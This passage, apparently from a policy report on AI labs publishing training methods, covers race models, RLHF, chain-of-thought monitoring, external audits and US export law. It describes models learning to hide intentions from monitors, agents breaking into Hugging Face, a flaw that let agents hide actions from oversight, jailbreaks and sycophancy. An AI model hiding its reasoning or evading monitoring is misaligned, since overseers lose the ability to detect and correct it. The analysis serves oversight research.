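The results differ when teams know more. The table gives the chance of disaster for an enmity of 0.5, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, $\mu=1$ | Five teams, $\mu=1$ | Two teams, $\mu=6$ | Five teams, $\mu=6$ |
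|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 19% |

More teams usually mean more risk, with two exceptions. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and skill matters enough, they all choose complete safety, and extra teams make no difference. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

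Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. In their model, a newcomer affects the risk only by changing who wins and how much safety the teams choose, whereas in the simple formula it adds a separate chance of failure. The two models describe different dangers, and both could exist at once.

In this model, publication would affect more than the number of teams. If it makes teams more equal in capability, $\mu$ falls and teams gain more by cutting corners. If it shows how advanced each team is, the race moves towards the bottom row of the table, which is never safer than the top row. But Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technologies or discoveries as a way to build trust, and lower enmity always reduces the risk. The model doesn't determine which of these effects would be largest.

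*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies a race in which teams imitate whichever strategy has done best. A team that ignores safety works $s$ times as fast ($s$ now stands for speed) but has a probability $p_r$ of a setback that wipes out its winnings. When two teams compete for a prize that is close, they do better overall if both are safe, provided $p_r$ exceeds $1-1/s$. But imitation leads them towards safety only if $p_r$ exceeds $1-1/(3s)$. If an unsafe team works 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When $p_r$ is between the two thresholds, teams drift towards ignoring safety even though they would all be better off being safe.

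The upper threshold rises when there are more than two teams, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins. Han and colleagues also find that when the risk of a setback is low, recklessness makes the teams better off as a group. That conclusion is based only on the teams' own gains and losses, so it hardly applies to a catastrophe that would harm everyone else.

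### How the number of companies affects their speed

A more recent model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), connects the number of companies to the pace of research. It covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. Reaching the more advanced AI earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins them all.

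| Companies | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose the strength of the competition so that three companies would spend half their computing power on research. The other figures follow from those choices and several more, and Gan calls them illustrative.

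In this version, Gan divides a fixed hazard among the companies, so at a given speed their total danger is the same however many there are. The risk in the table therefore grows only because companies race harder when there are more of them. With each added company, every company has one more rival to take the prize from and bears a smaller share of the danger it creates. Gan also tried giving every company its own fixed hazard, as in the simple formula. Companies may then do less research as others join, but the total risk still rises with each added company, from one to five. This result comes from particular numerical examples, and Gan doesn't claim that it holds in general.

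The same paper contains one of the better arguments for openness. If every company publishes its capability findings immediately, they all advance together and none can get ahead, which removes the reason to race. Each company's research also moves everyone closer to danger, so each accounts for the full hazard of its own work. In the model, the companies then slow down to the pace they would choose under a common rule.

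This challenges the assumption that publication leaves each developer's behaviour unchanged. But Gan's result concerns a fixed group of companies that all publish everything at once. It leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read the findings. Gan also notes that delaying publication gives a company a head start, and that private research restores the incentive to speed up. Opponents of publication worry mainly about followers who read others' published work and keep their own private, and the result doesn't cover such followers.

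The size of the effects is even less certain than their direction. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule reduces it to about 4%, so the benefit is 21 percentage points instead of 69. If that chance is below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the research spending that Gan assumes. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, although these aren't limited to a fast transition like the one in the model.

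### Whether the first developer carries most of the risk

One objection to the simple formula is that it treats the tenth developer to reach a dangerous level as if it were the first. The first developer must train a kind of system that nobody understands. If that leads to catastrophe, it happens before any follower arrives. Otherwise, followers can learn how such systems behave and copy what worked. Suppose the first attempt has a 20% risk of catastrophe and each of the next ten has a 1% risk. The followers together then add less than 8 percentage points to the total risk, so reducing their number would achieve much less than making the first developer more careful.

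*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, from state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world. The objection is strong if most of the danger is step hazard, because the leader takes each new step first. But state hazard grows as more developers run such models for longer. Gan's baseline assumes that each accounts for half of the risk from full-speed development, but nobody has measured the real proportions.

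Proponents of restraint can reply that a careful developer's success doesn't show that a careless one will succeed. A follower may skip the precautions that made the leader's system safe, or not know about them. The objection also has little force against concerns about misuse. If terrorists can use a system to make a biological weapon, the first developer's control over its own copy won't stop them.

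Publishing a training method could raise the risk even if only the first developer to succeed can cause a disaster. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, which is built on that assumption, having more competitors usually makes the winner less careful. Publication could also change who wins.

A related objection is that the leader's systems could protect everyone from later ones, for example by repairing software before weaker models can attack it. This challenges the assumption that a follower poses the same risk whenever it arrives. Gan assumes that a year of safety research cuts the hazard at each capability level to about 36% of what it was. If the ten followers in the first example arrived after such a year and benefited fully from it, each would have a yearly risk of about 1.1% instead of 3%, and the total would be 13% instead of 28%. However, *Risk Ceilings and Development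 Deadlines* notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

A leader might use its advantage to stop its rivals altogether. Barnett and Scher discuss this as a possible strategy for the United States and consider it reckless. The country would have to keep a large lead, prevent theft and sabotage, keep control of a rapidly improving system, and turn technical superiority into lasting power over other states. Barnett and Scher think that reducing the number of developers this way would reduce misuse compared with today's private competition, but that the risk of losing control would remain high and that war and permanent authoritarian rule would become more likely.

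Publishing training methods shortens the time the leader has to prepare, so the need for defence is a weak argument for publishing. It is a better argument against trying to stop the leaders as well as the followers.

### Scrutiny and small failures

Competitors have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems, and they may notice some that the developer has missed. If so, each newcomer lowers the others' risk while adding its own, but the reduction would have to be large to keep the total from rising. In the independent model with three developers at 1%, adding an equally careful fourth would leave the total unchanged only if it cut every developer's risk, including its own, by a quarter. If the fourth started at 3%, every developer's risk would have to fall by half. With all ten careless followers, it would have to fall by about 91%.

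Scrutiny could still be worthwhile, particularly from outsiders who examine systems without building any, because they reduce the risk without adding to it. Existing developers would also provide some of the benefit.

Small accidents might make developers more careful before a large one happens, so that $p_i$ falls over time. OpenAI, for example, responded with a partial pause after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Having more developers could even help if it produced warnings earlier. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, thinks developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island because it would turn the public and regulators against them. The survey also includes a proposal for developers to jointly own an insurance company, through which they would police each other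 and set minimum standards.

Another expert in the survey expects competition to have worse effects in AI than it had in the car and chemical industries, because the winner may take everything. Warnings also help only if developers recognise them and tell each other about them. Carlsmith gives a reason to expect fewer warnings as AI systems improve. A system that pursues the wrong goals and can predict how people will react has reason to avoid small misdeeds that would get it corrected. People may get better at detecting such systems, but a long period without accidents could mean either that the systems are safe or that they have learned what their developers look for.

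## Whether withholding capability methods also withholds safety techniques

A developer that keeps its training methods secret may also hold back techniques that would make other companies' models safer. Companies that reach the same capability level anyway would then have worse safeguards. How much risk this adds depends on whether the developer can publish its safety techniques without also explaining how to build a more capable model.

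### Human feedback as a safety method and a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows how hard it can be to separate safety techniques from capability methods. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described it in 2017 as a step towards safe AI, because it lets people teach a system a goal that nobody can write as a formula, such as being helpful without doing harm.

In a language model's training, the reward comes from the reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives every answer a score $r$, and the usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

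$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit people's actual choices as well as possible. The developer then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers, but penalises it for straying too far from its original behaviour. The reward model only estimates what people like, so training the language model too hard on its scores makes it produce answers that score well but that people would dislike.

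A model fresh from pre-training may respond to a question with five similar questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. People comparing answers prefer ones that do what they asked and mark down insults and invented facts, so training on their comparisons makes a model both more useful and better behaved. When OpenAI tested this on GPT-3 in 2022, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way, with RLHF, to those of the original 175-billion-weight GPT-3. The RLHF models were also more truthful and wrote less abusive text.

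RLHF is also the insight that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine someone stealing before publication. The thief would have gained better-aligned models as well as more usable ones. (Alignment means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend.)

If OpenAI and DeepMind had kept RLHF to themselves, the world might have been safer from deliberate misuse. A model that follows instructions well is more useful to a criminal, and anyone who holds the weights can train its refusals away with little compute. The effect on accidents is less clear, because other developers would have had weaker models but also worse ways to steer them.

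### Sorting techniques by what they add to capability

Some other safety techniques are easier to separate from capability, and some are harder. The table sorts them by what a follower would gain from their publication.

| Relation to capability | Examples | What a follower gains |
|---|---|---|
| Adds little | Tests for dangerous abilities, some interpretability work (the study of what happens inside a network) | Ways to find problems |
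| Improves both | RLHF, training a model to reason about written rules | A better-behaved and more useful model |
| Makes sense only with knowledge of the training | Combining safety training with reinforcement learning on hard tasks, judging whether a model's written reasoning is informative | Little, unless the developer describes the training too |

Developers already publish safety tests. OpenAI, for example, has released datasets and code for measuring how much a model's written reasoning reveals about what it is doing, so that other companies can report the same measurements. It held back some tests that rely on private or restricted data.

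Even a test can add capability, though. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a program can check, and an automatic test of whether a model can break into a network is one, so a state that wanted a model that was better at hacking could train on it. Interpretability can also add capability. Goodfire, a company that will study OpenAI's models from the inside, plans to monitor and debug training runs, and a developer that can see why a run is going wrong can fix it sooner.

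Training a model to reason about written rules, which OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, is a clearer case of improving both capability and safety. OpenAI says its o3 and o4-mini models can reason about its safety policies when a prompt might be unsafe. Its description of a later model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, says this reasoning makes answers more helpful and the model harder to trick. Publishing the technique probably helps a follower less than publishing RLHF did, because it works only on a model that already reasons well, and training one is the expensive part. But the technique doesn't depend on the content of the rules, so a developer could use it just as well to make a model obey a military's instructions.

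Techniques that depend on the details of training are the hardest to share. Buck, of Redwood Research, gives the example of character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Very little is publicly known about how frontier companies do it. How they combine safety training with reinforcement learning for capability could matter a good deal for predicting whether a model will scheme against its developer. Buck considers this the most important kind of information that employees have and outsiders lack. Some employees told Buck that this information had moderately changed their views on the danger of misaligned AI, while others said it had made little difference.

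OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives more direct evidence of the connection. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and its monitorability is how well a reader can detect unsafe behaviour from it. The study used two indirect measures, and a rise in either suggests worse monitorability. One is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, since a model that can do this might also plan harm without writing the plan down. The other is how well a model can control what its reasoning looks like.

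Better pre-training and some architectural changes raised the first measure, and reinforcement learning and training on other models' outputs could raise the second. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. It calls the measures imperfect, but if they are roughly right, outsiders need to know about a model's architecture, reinforcement learning and data sources to judge how far to trust its reasoning. Frontier developers keep all of these largely secret.

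### Whether capable models become safe anyway

Followers would lose little from secrecy about safety techniques if models became safer just by becoming more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether scores on common safety benchmarks rise with capability.

They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests and calculated the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability and, where they could estimate it, by training compute. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means they are opposite. Capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark with a similar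 correlation with capability is hard to distinguish from a capability test. In the table, a higher score on any benchmark means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability (%) | Correlation with compute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| MT-Bench | Writing answers that people would prefer | 78.7 | 79.8 |
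| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5 | 2.8 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text-based games | −49.9 | −31.6 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −66.8 | −66.8 |

The figure for MT-Bench fits the history of RLHF, since the benchmark rewards the kind of answer that human feedback encourages. A high correlation shows that a company can raise a safety score by training a stronger model, without doing any safety work. Ren and colleagues warn that companies could then advertise ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. However, the correlation doesn't show that every technique for raising a safety score also raises capability.

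A follower that trains a larger model will therefore probably do better on ETHICS and TruthfulQA whether or not anyone shares safety techniques with it. But the more capable models were more sycophantic, so a follower needs a specific remedy for sycophancy and would lose something if the leaders kept theirs secret. The study predates the current reasoning models, so the figures may have changed, but it gives no reason to think that making a model more capable is enough to make it safe in general. ETHICS also tests only whether a model knows what is right, not whether it acts accordingly.

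### A rule that OpenAI could publish safely

In September 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for the reinforcement learning of frontier models. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. These graders are language models that read an attempt and help decide its reward.

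*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains the reason for this rule. Developers reward models for answers that show no intention to misbehave, but if they don't reward or punish the reasoning, such an intention may still appear there. A separate program can then read the reasoning and raise an alarm. If a grader marks down reasoning that mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI relies heavily on this kind of monitoring. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that it now monitors frontier models in most settings, including all internal settings where the models use tools.

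To copy the rule, a follower has to send the grader only the model's answer, without the reasoning. Reasoning models already mark where the reasoning ends and the answer begins, so the change may take only a few lines of code. The follower doesn't need to know OpenAI's architecture, data or reinforcement learning algorithm. Publication reveals that OpenAI uses language models as graders, but other companies had already described doing the same. The idea of not grading the reasoning had also been public since at least 2025.

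DeepSeek's R1 is an example of why publishing the rule could help. In R1's final round of training, one network scored the whole response, including the reasoning, for safety, while another scored only the final answer for helpfulness. The reward for keeping to one language also applied to the reasoning. A developer that copied R1 step by step would have copied these choices too, and the recipe included no warning that they could teach a model to hide its intentions.

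The rule is harder to follow than to understand. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several times when Anthropic broke it by accident. One technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward calculation and went unnoticed through the training of three models. An earlier, smaller error of the same kind had also affected one of the three, Opus 4.6, and a miscommunication had affected Opus 4 before that.

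OpenAI made the same mistake and found it by building a system that searches its training runs for exposed reasoning. A follower might benefit more from a system like this than from the rule. But such software has to fit a company's own training code, so sharing it would be harder for OpenAI and might reveal more.

### What followers have adopted

DeepSeek's papers are the best public evidence that followers use published safety methods. The two scoring networks in R1's final stage come directly from RLHF, although DeepSeek had a language model make the comparisons for the helpfulness network. The peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper also contains a safety evaluation, which DeepSeek expanded in response to referees' comments. The evaluation uses public tests that others wrote, including BBQ, a test of social bias, and HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

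DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher when a separate filter screens the conversation. It warned that users could trick R1 into giving dangerous instructions, which its better reasoning makes more workable, and that anyone could train the protections out of the public weights. DeepSeek was fairly candid about these risks, and outside review helped bring that about. But it published the evaluation eight months after releasing the weights, too late to affect that decision. The tests also provide little evidence about whether R1 could help an expert build a weapon or might resist human control.

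RLHF spread to nearly every company that sells a chatbot because customers like the result. Testing for catastrophic abilities earns a company little. In 2026, years after other developers had published examples of such tests, the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud an F for risk assessment. Followers seem most willing to adopt safety techniques that also improve the product, but publishing those techniques adds the most to capability. A few companies are weak evidence for a general rule. Still, if leaders publish only their tests, followers are unlikely to run them without pressure from customers or governments.

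### What outsiders cannot check

Secrecy also harms everyone who has to rely on a developer's claims about safety. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* shows in detail how this happens. OpenAI found that graders saw the reasoning of several released models during training, and argued that this probably did no serious harm. It gave Redwood a draft to criticise before publication.

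OpenAI's two main pieces of evidence were that letting graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards they gave, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed about the same through the affected training. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion and estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry. It also described how a real problem could exist despite this evidence.

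Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader scored, and the grader marked it down each time. The grader scored 1.5% of all attempts, so this would happen in 1.5 of every 100,000 attempts. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Neither of OpenAI's measurements would detect an effect that small, but over a very long training run it might teach the model to stop mentioning its goals.

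Whether the affected samples were enough to change the models' reasoning depends on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did, which OpenAI withholds as commercially sensitive. Redwood could only guess that the run used perhaps ten trillion tokens, far more than in nearly all published research on the question. OpenAI ran its own experiments, all but one of which involved more affected samples than any of the released models. The reasoning did not change in the ways OpenAI measured. Redwood found this convincing for those properties, but not for rare remarks about goals. Outsiders therefore need to know the scale of training to check a safety claim, but competitors would like to know it too.

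A model's reasoning creates a similar conflict. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, argues for withholding exact reasoning from competitors who could train on it. O'Shei (2026) summarises the results in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. Student models learned coding and defensive security better from exact reasoning than from summaries. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

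O’Shei objects that customers need to see the reasoning to notice when an agent stops following orders, ideally before it does something destructive. The objection is sound, but OpenAI's concern is also reasonable, because competitors could train their models on the same text that would warn customers. A developer could show the reasoning only to customers it trusts, but the rest would get only a summary.

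Tight security can keep even a company's own staff from examining its training methods. RAND illustrates this with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who works on training data and needs to know how a colleague's recipe responds to different data mixtures. At the third of RAND's five security levels, she gets a summary that leaves out the techniques, and at the fifth she doesn't know who works on the recipe. A safety researcher trying to find out what the graders can see would face the same barriers unless the company made an exception.

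Buck believes that outsiders currently learn enough to make reasonable decisions, and that most of what researchers know about misalignment risk doesn't depend on details such as training settings or the choice of algorithm. But Buck expects this to change if AI systems start to greatly speed up AI research. A developer confident in its lead would then have less reason to release its models, and information two months old might be nearly useless.

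### Publishing selectively

The simplest reply to both problems is that developers can publish safety work and withhold the rest. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues reviewed how biologists, nuclear scientists and computer security researchers handle dangerous findings, and recommended that AI companies set up boards of safety and security staff to review findings before release. They point out that a company can publish findings later but cannot take a publication back, which favours caution when the effects are unclear.

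Selective publication works well for tests and simple rules, such as hiding reasoning from graders. It works badly for methods like RLHF, where the safety technique and the capability method are the same thing. It is also difficult to sort safety techniques from capability methods. Ren and colleagues found that they could not reliably predict which safety benchmarks would track capability without measuring them, and a review board would have to judge a new technique before anyone had used it widely.

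The company's interests also distort its choice of what to publish. It has commercial reasons to withhold valuable techniques and an incentive to publish the safety results that make it look good. A board made up of its own employees is a weak check on either motive.

### Sharing privately

Wasil and colleagues also suggest sharing findings with selected people, such as safety researchers or screened applicants, and storing unpublished work in private repositories with time stamps. The time stamps would presumably let researchers prove later that they made a discovery first, which matters to people whose careers depend on publishing.

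Sharing techniques privately with trusted researchers can reach more outside experts than publishing only harmless work, because those researchers can see safety techniques that also add capability. But the followers who most need safety techniques are the ones a leader is least likely to trust, such as a company that already takes little care or one in a rival country. Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely, especially for an idea that someone can explain in a conversation.

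### Letting auditors in

Outside auditors can check a safety claim without the developer publishing the method behind it. METR and Redwood Research tried this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Among other flaws, they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring system. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this flaw from published papers.

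OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, so the public learned much less than the company did. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the auditors could not independently disclose what it had removed. AI companies fear that people working in their offices will take secrets to competitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the auditors had not verified the fixes.

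In November, OpenAI signed agreements for longer assessments by METR, Goodfire, Transluce and Apollo Research. Zvi sets out the terms for Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI could detect reasoning behind such behaviour. They can see training data and unreleased models, including versions saved partway through training.

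OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's two public reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms are better than the summer pilot's. Zvi welcomes the agreements but notes that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

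Auditing of this kind depends on the developer's consent, so a careless company can decline. It also doesn't spread the techniques. A follower that reads Apollo's reports may learn whether OpenAI's safeguards work, but it will still have to work out how to build them.

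## What export law can and cannot do about training know-how

Developers choose which of their work to publish and which to keep private, but a government might want to make that choice itself. In the United States, its main tool would be the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and know-how that can also serve military purposes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. As of late 2026, the EAR restrict advanced chips in great detail but put few limits on sharing training methods privately and none on publishing them.

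### When know-how falls under the regulations

Whether someone needs a licence under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) depends on whether the regulations apply to the item, whether the Commerce Control List names it, and who will receive it, where and for what purpose. BIS's *Part 734* applies the regulations to every item in the United States and every item of American origin anywhere in the world, with certain exclusions. Items that are subject to the regulations but not named on the list are classed as EAR99. Exporters usually need a licence for these only if they are going to an embargoed country, a restricted organisation or a forbidden use such as a weapons programme.

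The items that export law covers include "technology". DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's export-control agency, gives the legal definition as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, among other activities. The information can take any form, including conversation. A training method seems to fit this definition, because a language model is software, which counts as an item, and a developer needs to know the method to make the model.

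Technology can count as exported without leaving the country. It is "released" when a foreign person learns it in a spoken or written exchange, or by inspecting something that reveals it. BIS treats a release inside the United States as a deemed export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, so a researcher born in China who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. American citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons, so these rules do not restrict what colleagues in the United States tell them. If a citizen or permanent resident later takes the method to an employer abroad, that is an ordinary export.

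The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, the version a computer runs. Training code is normally source code.

The regulations do not apply to published information. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, unclassified technology is published once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. A talk at an open conference or a post on a public website is enough, and neither needs BIS's permission. The same is true of a draft sent to foreign co-authors or reviewers, provided its author intends to make the content public if a journal or conference accepts it.

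This exclusion has two exceptions. The regulations still cover published encryption software unless it meets extra conditions, and they still cover files that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a gun. BIS has therefore overridden the exclusion for narrow classes of software and technology, but not for AI.

A separate exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (section 734.8) excludes these results from the regulations as long as the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the exclusion applies whether or not a journal accepts the work. But if a company decides to keep a result proprietary, the regulations apply to that result from then on. Frontier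 developers now publish so little about training that much of their research may not qualify.

The developer thus largely decides whether the law applies, because the regulations cover a method while it is secret but not once it is published. Section 734.8 permits some checks before publication, such as one that only protects patent rights. The review boards that Wasil and colleagues recommended would be a different kind of restriction if they could withhold a method as dangerous, so the method would probably stay under the regulations until a board cleared it.

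### An explanation in California and a paper on arXiv

Suppose a researcher at an AI company in California explains an unpublished training method to a colleague, a Chinese citizen on a work visa. A month later, the researcher posts a paper describing the method on arXiv, a public website for scientific papers.

If the company meant to keep the method secret when the researcher explained it, the explanation was a deemed export to China. The researcher probably didn't need a licence, because the method was probably EAR99. If the listener had been an engineer visiting from Z.ai, the researcher might have needed one. Z.ai is on the Entity List, and licence requirements for organisations on that list often cover EAR99 items.

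If the researchers were free to publish and already intended to, the conversation probably counted as fundamental research, which the regulations don't cover. Once the paper is online, the colleague can take it to China, teach it there or use it to train a model, all without a licence.

The last column of the table supposes that BIS had put the method on the control list and required a licence for China.

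| Event | Do the regulations apply? | Licence needed now? | Licence needed if BIS listed the method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a method the company means to keep secret | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Explaining fundamental research the team intends to publish | No | No | No |
| Posting the paper on arXiv | No | No | No |

Even if a training method were on the export control list, a researcher would need permission only to share it privately with a foreign colleague, not to publish it. Export law could therefore slow the spread of methods through staff and private contacts, but not through publication.

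Section 734.7 does not require the owner's consent to publication, but an employer can still dismiss or sue a researcher who publishes its trade secrets. Contracts and trade-secret law restrict staff from disclosing unpublished methods much more directly than export law does.

### Whether the control list covers training methods

The list appears to have no entry for methods of training general-purpose AI models. Several entries cover advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but "technology" here means know-how about the hardware. An entry for a particular weapon might cover a method for training its guidance software. Neither kind of entry would cover GRPO, RLHF or a recipe for pre-training a language model.

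The nearest thing to such an entry was 4E091, which covered model weights. BIS created it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule also introduced a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips.

As the law firm King & Spalding explained, the entry applied only to closed models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations. DeepSeek-V3 would have been exempt on both grounds, because its weights are public and its training used about $3.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP. A developer could also have removed any model from the control by releasing its weights, just as publishing a method removes it from the regulations.

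The rule extended to weights that a company produced abroad with controlled American chips, even if it had modified them by further training. It would have restricted a finished model's weights but not the method used to train them. That makes sense if the worry is that someone will steal a model and run it, but it does little to stop a less advanced developer from training the next one.

BIS never enforced 4E091, the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to GAO, the auditing agency of Congress. On 13 May the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced plans to rescind and replace it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked the head of GAO to determine the announcement's legal status. The control stayed in the regulations for eighteen months after the announcement,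 until November 2026, but companies did not have to comply with it.

### The letter to Anthropic in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied worldwide and included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that an American company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

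Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Commerce withdrew the requirement on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing it.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets BIS tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Commerce relied on a section of the regulations about military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, and on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Lawyers raised several objections:

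- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The letter did not identify any controlled item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use.
- BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code.
- The military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreign person in the world, whatever they wanted the model for.

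Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the meaning of "release". A customer who sends a prompt and gets an answer never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Commerce could reply that customers can distil the model and so eventually get what the technology itself would have given them. The essay compares this to object code, which the deemed-export rule leaves out even though skilled people can sometimes, with effort, recover source code from it.

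That comparison is imperfect, because distillation can be cheap, as it was with R1. But distilling a model doesn't pass on the method used to train it, so it is hard to call distillation a release of that method.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor whom the essay discusses, has suggested another theory, under which a single answer might count as technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item, such as an advanced chip. This theory avoids the problem with "release", since the user plainly receives the answer. But it would justify controls on particular answers, whereas the letter restricted the models as a whole.

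Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive annulled. Commerce withdrew the directive a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide and the legal questions unresolved.

Most of these objections would be weaker if Commerce used a similar letter to restrict a secret training method. An engineer who explains the method to a foreign colleague clearly releases information, and no past advice about cloud services contradicts that. Commerce would still need a legal basis for requiring a licence. Mayer Brown mentions one possibility, 0Y521, a temporary class on the control list that BIS can use while it decides on a permanent entry. So the government could probably restrict talk about unpublished methods quite quickly, despite having no standing rule on them.

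The two weeks in which Anthropic's foreign staff needed licences also give an idea of the drawbacks. American developers employ many people from abroad, and a licence requirement for training methods would make some of them wait for permission to read their own team's code. It might also persuade a few to take jobs in other countries, and they would take much of what they know with them.

### The rule of November 2026

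BIS published its replacement for the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, effective the same day. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule formally removed most of the old one, including 4E091, the entry for model weights. (The Trump administration now writes "super intelligence" where older rules had "artificial intelligence", so its documents call them "SI model weights".) The regulations no longer contain any entry specifically for model weights, and the new rule added none for training methods.

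The additions in BIS's new rule concern chips. Since 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence to obtain the most advanced American chips, even for their offices abroad, but many of them rented time on chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the existing limits this way.

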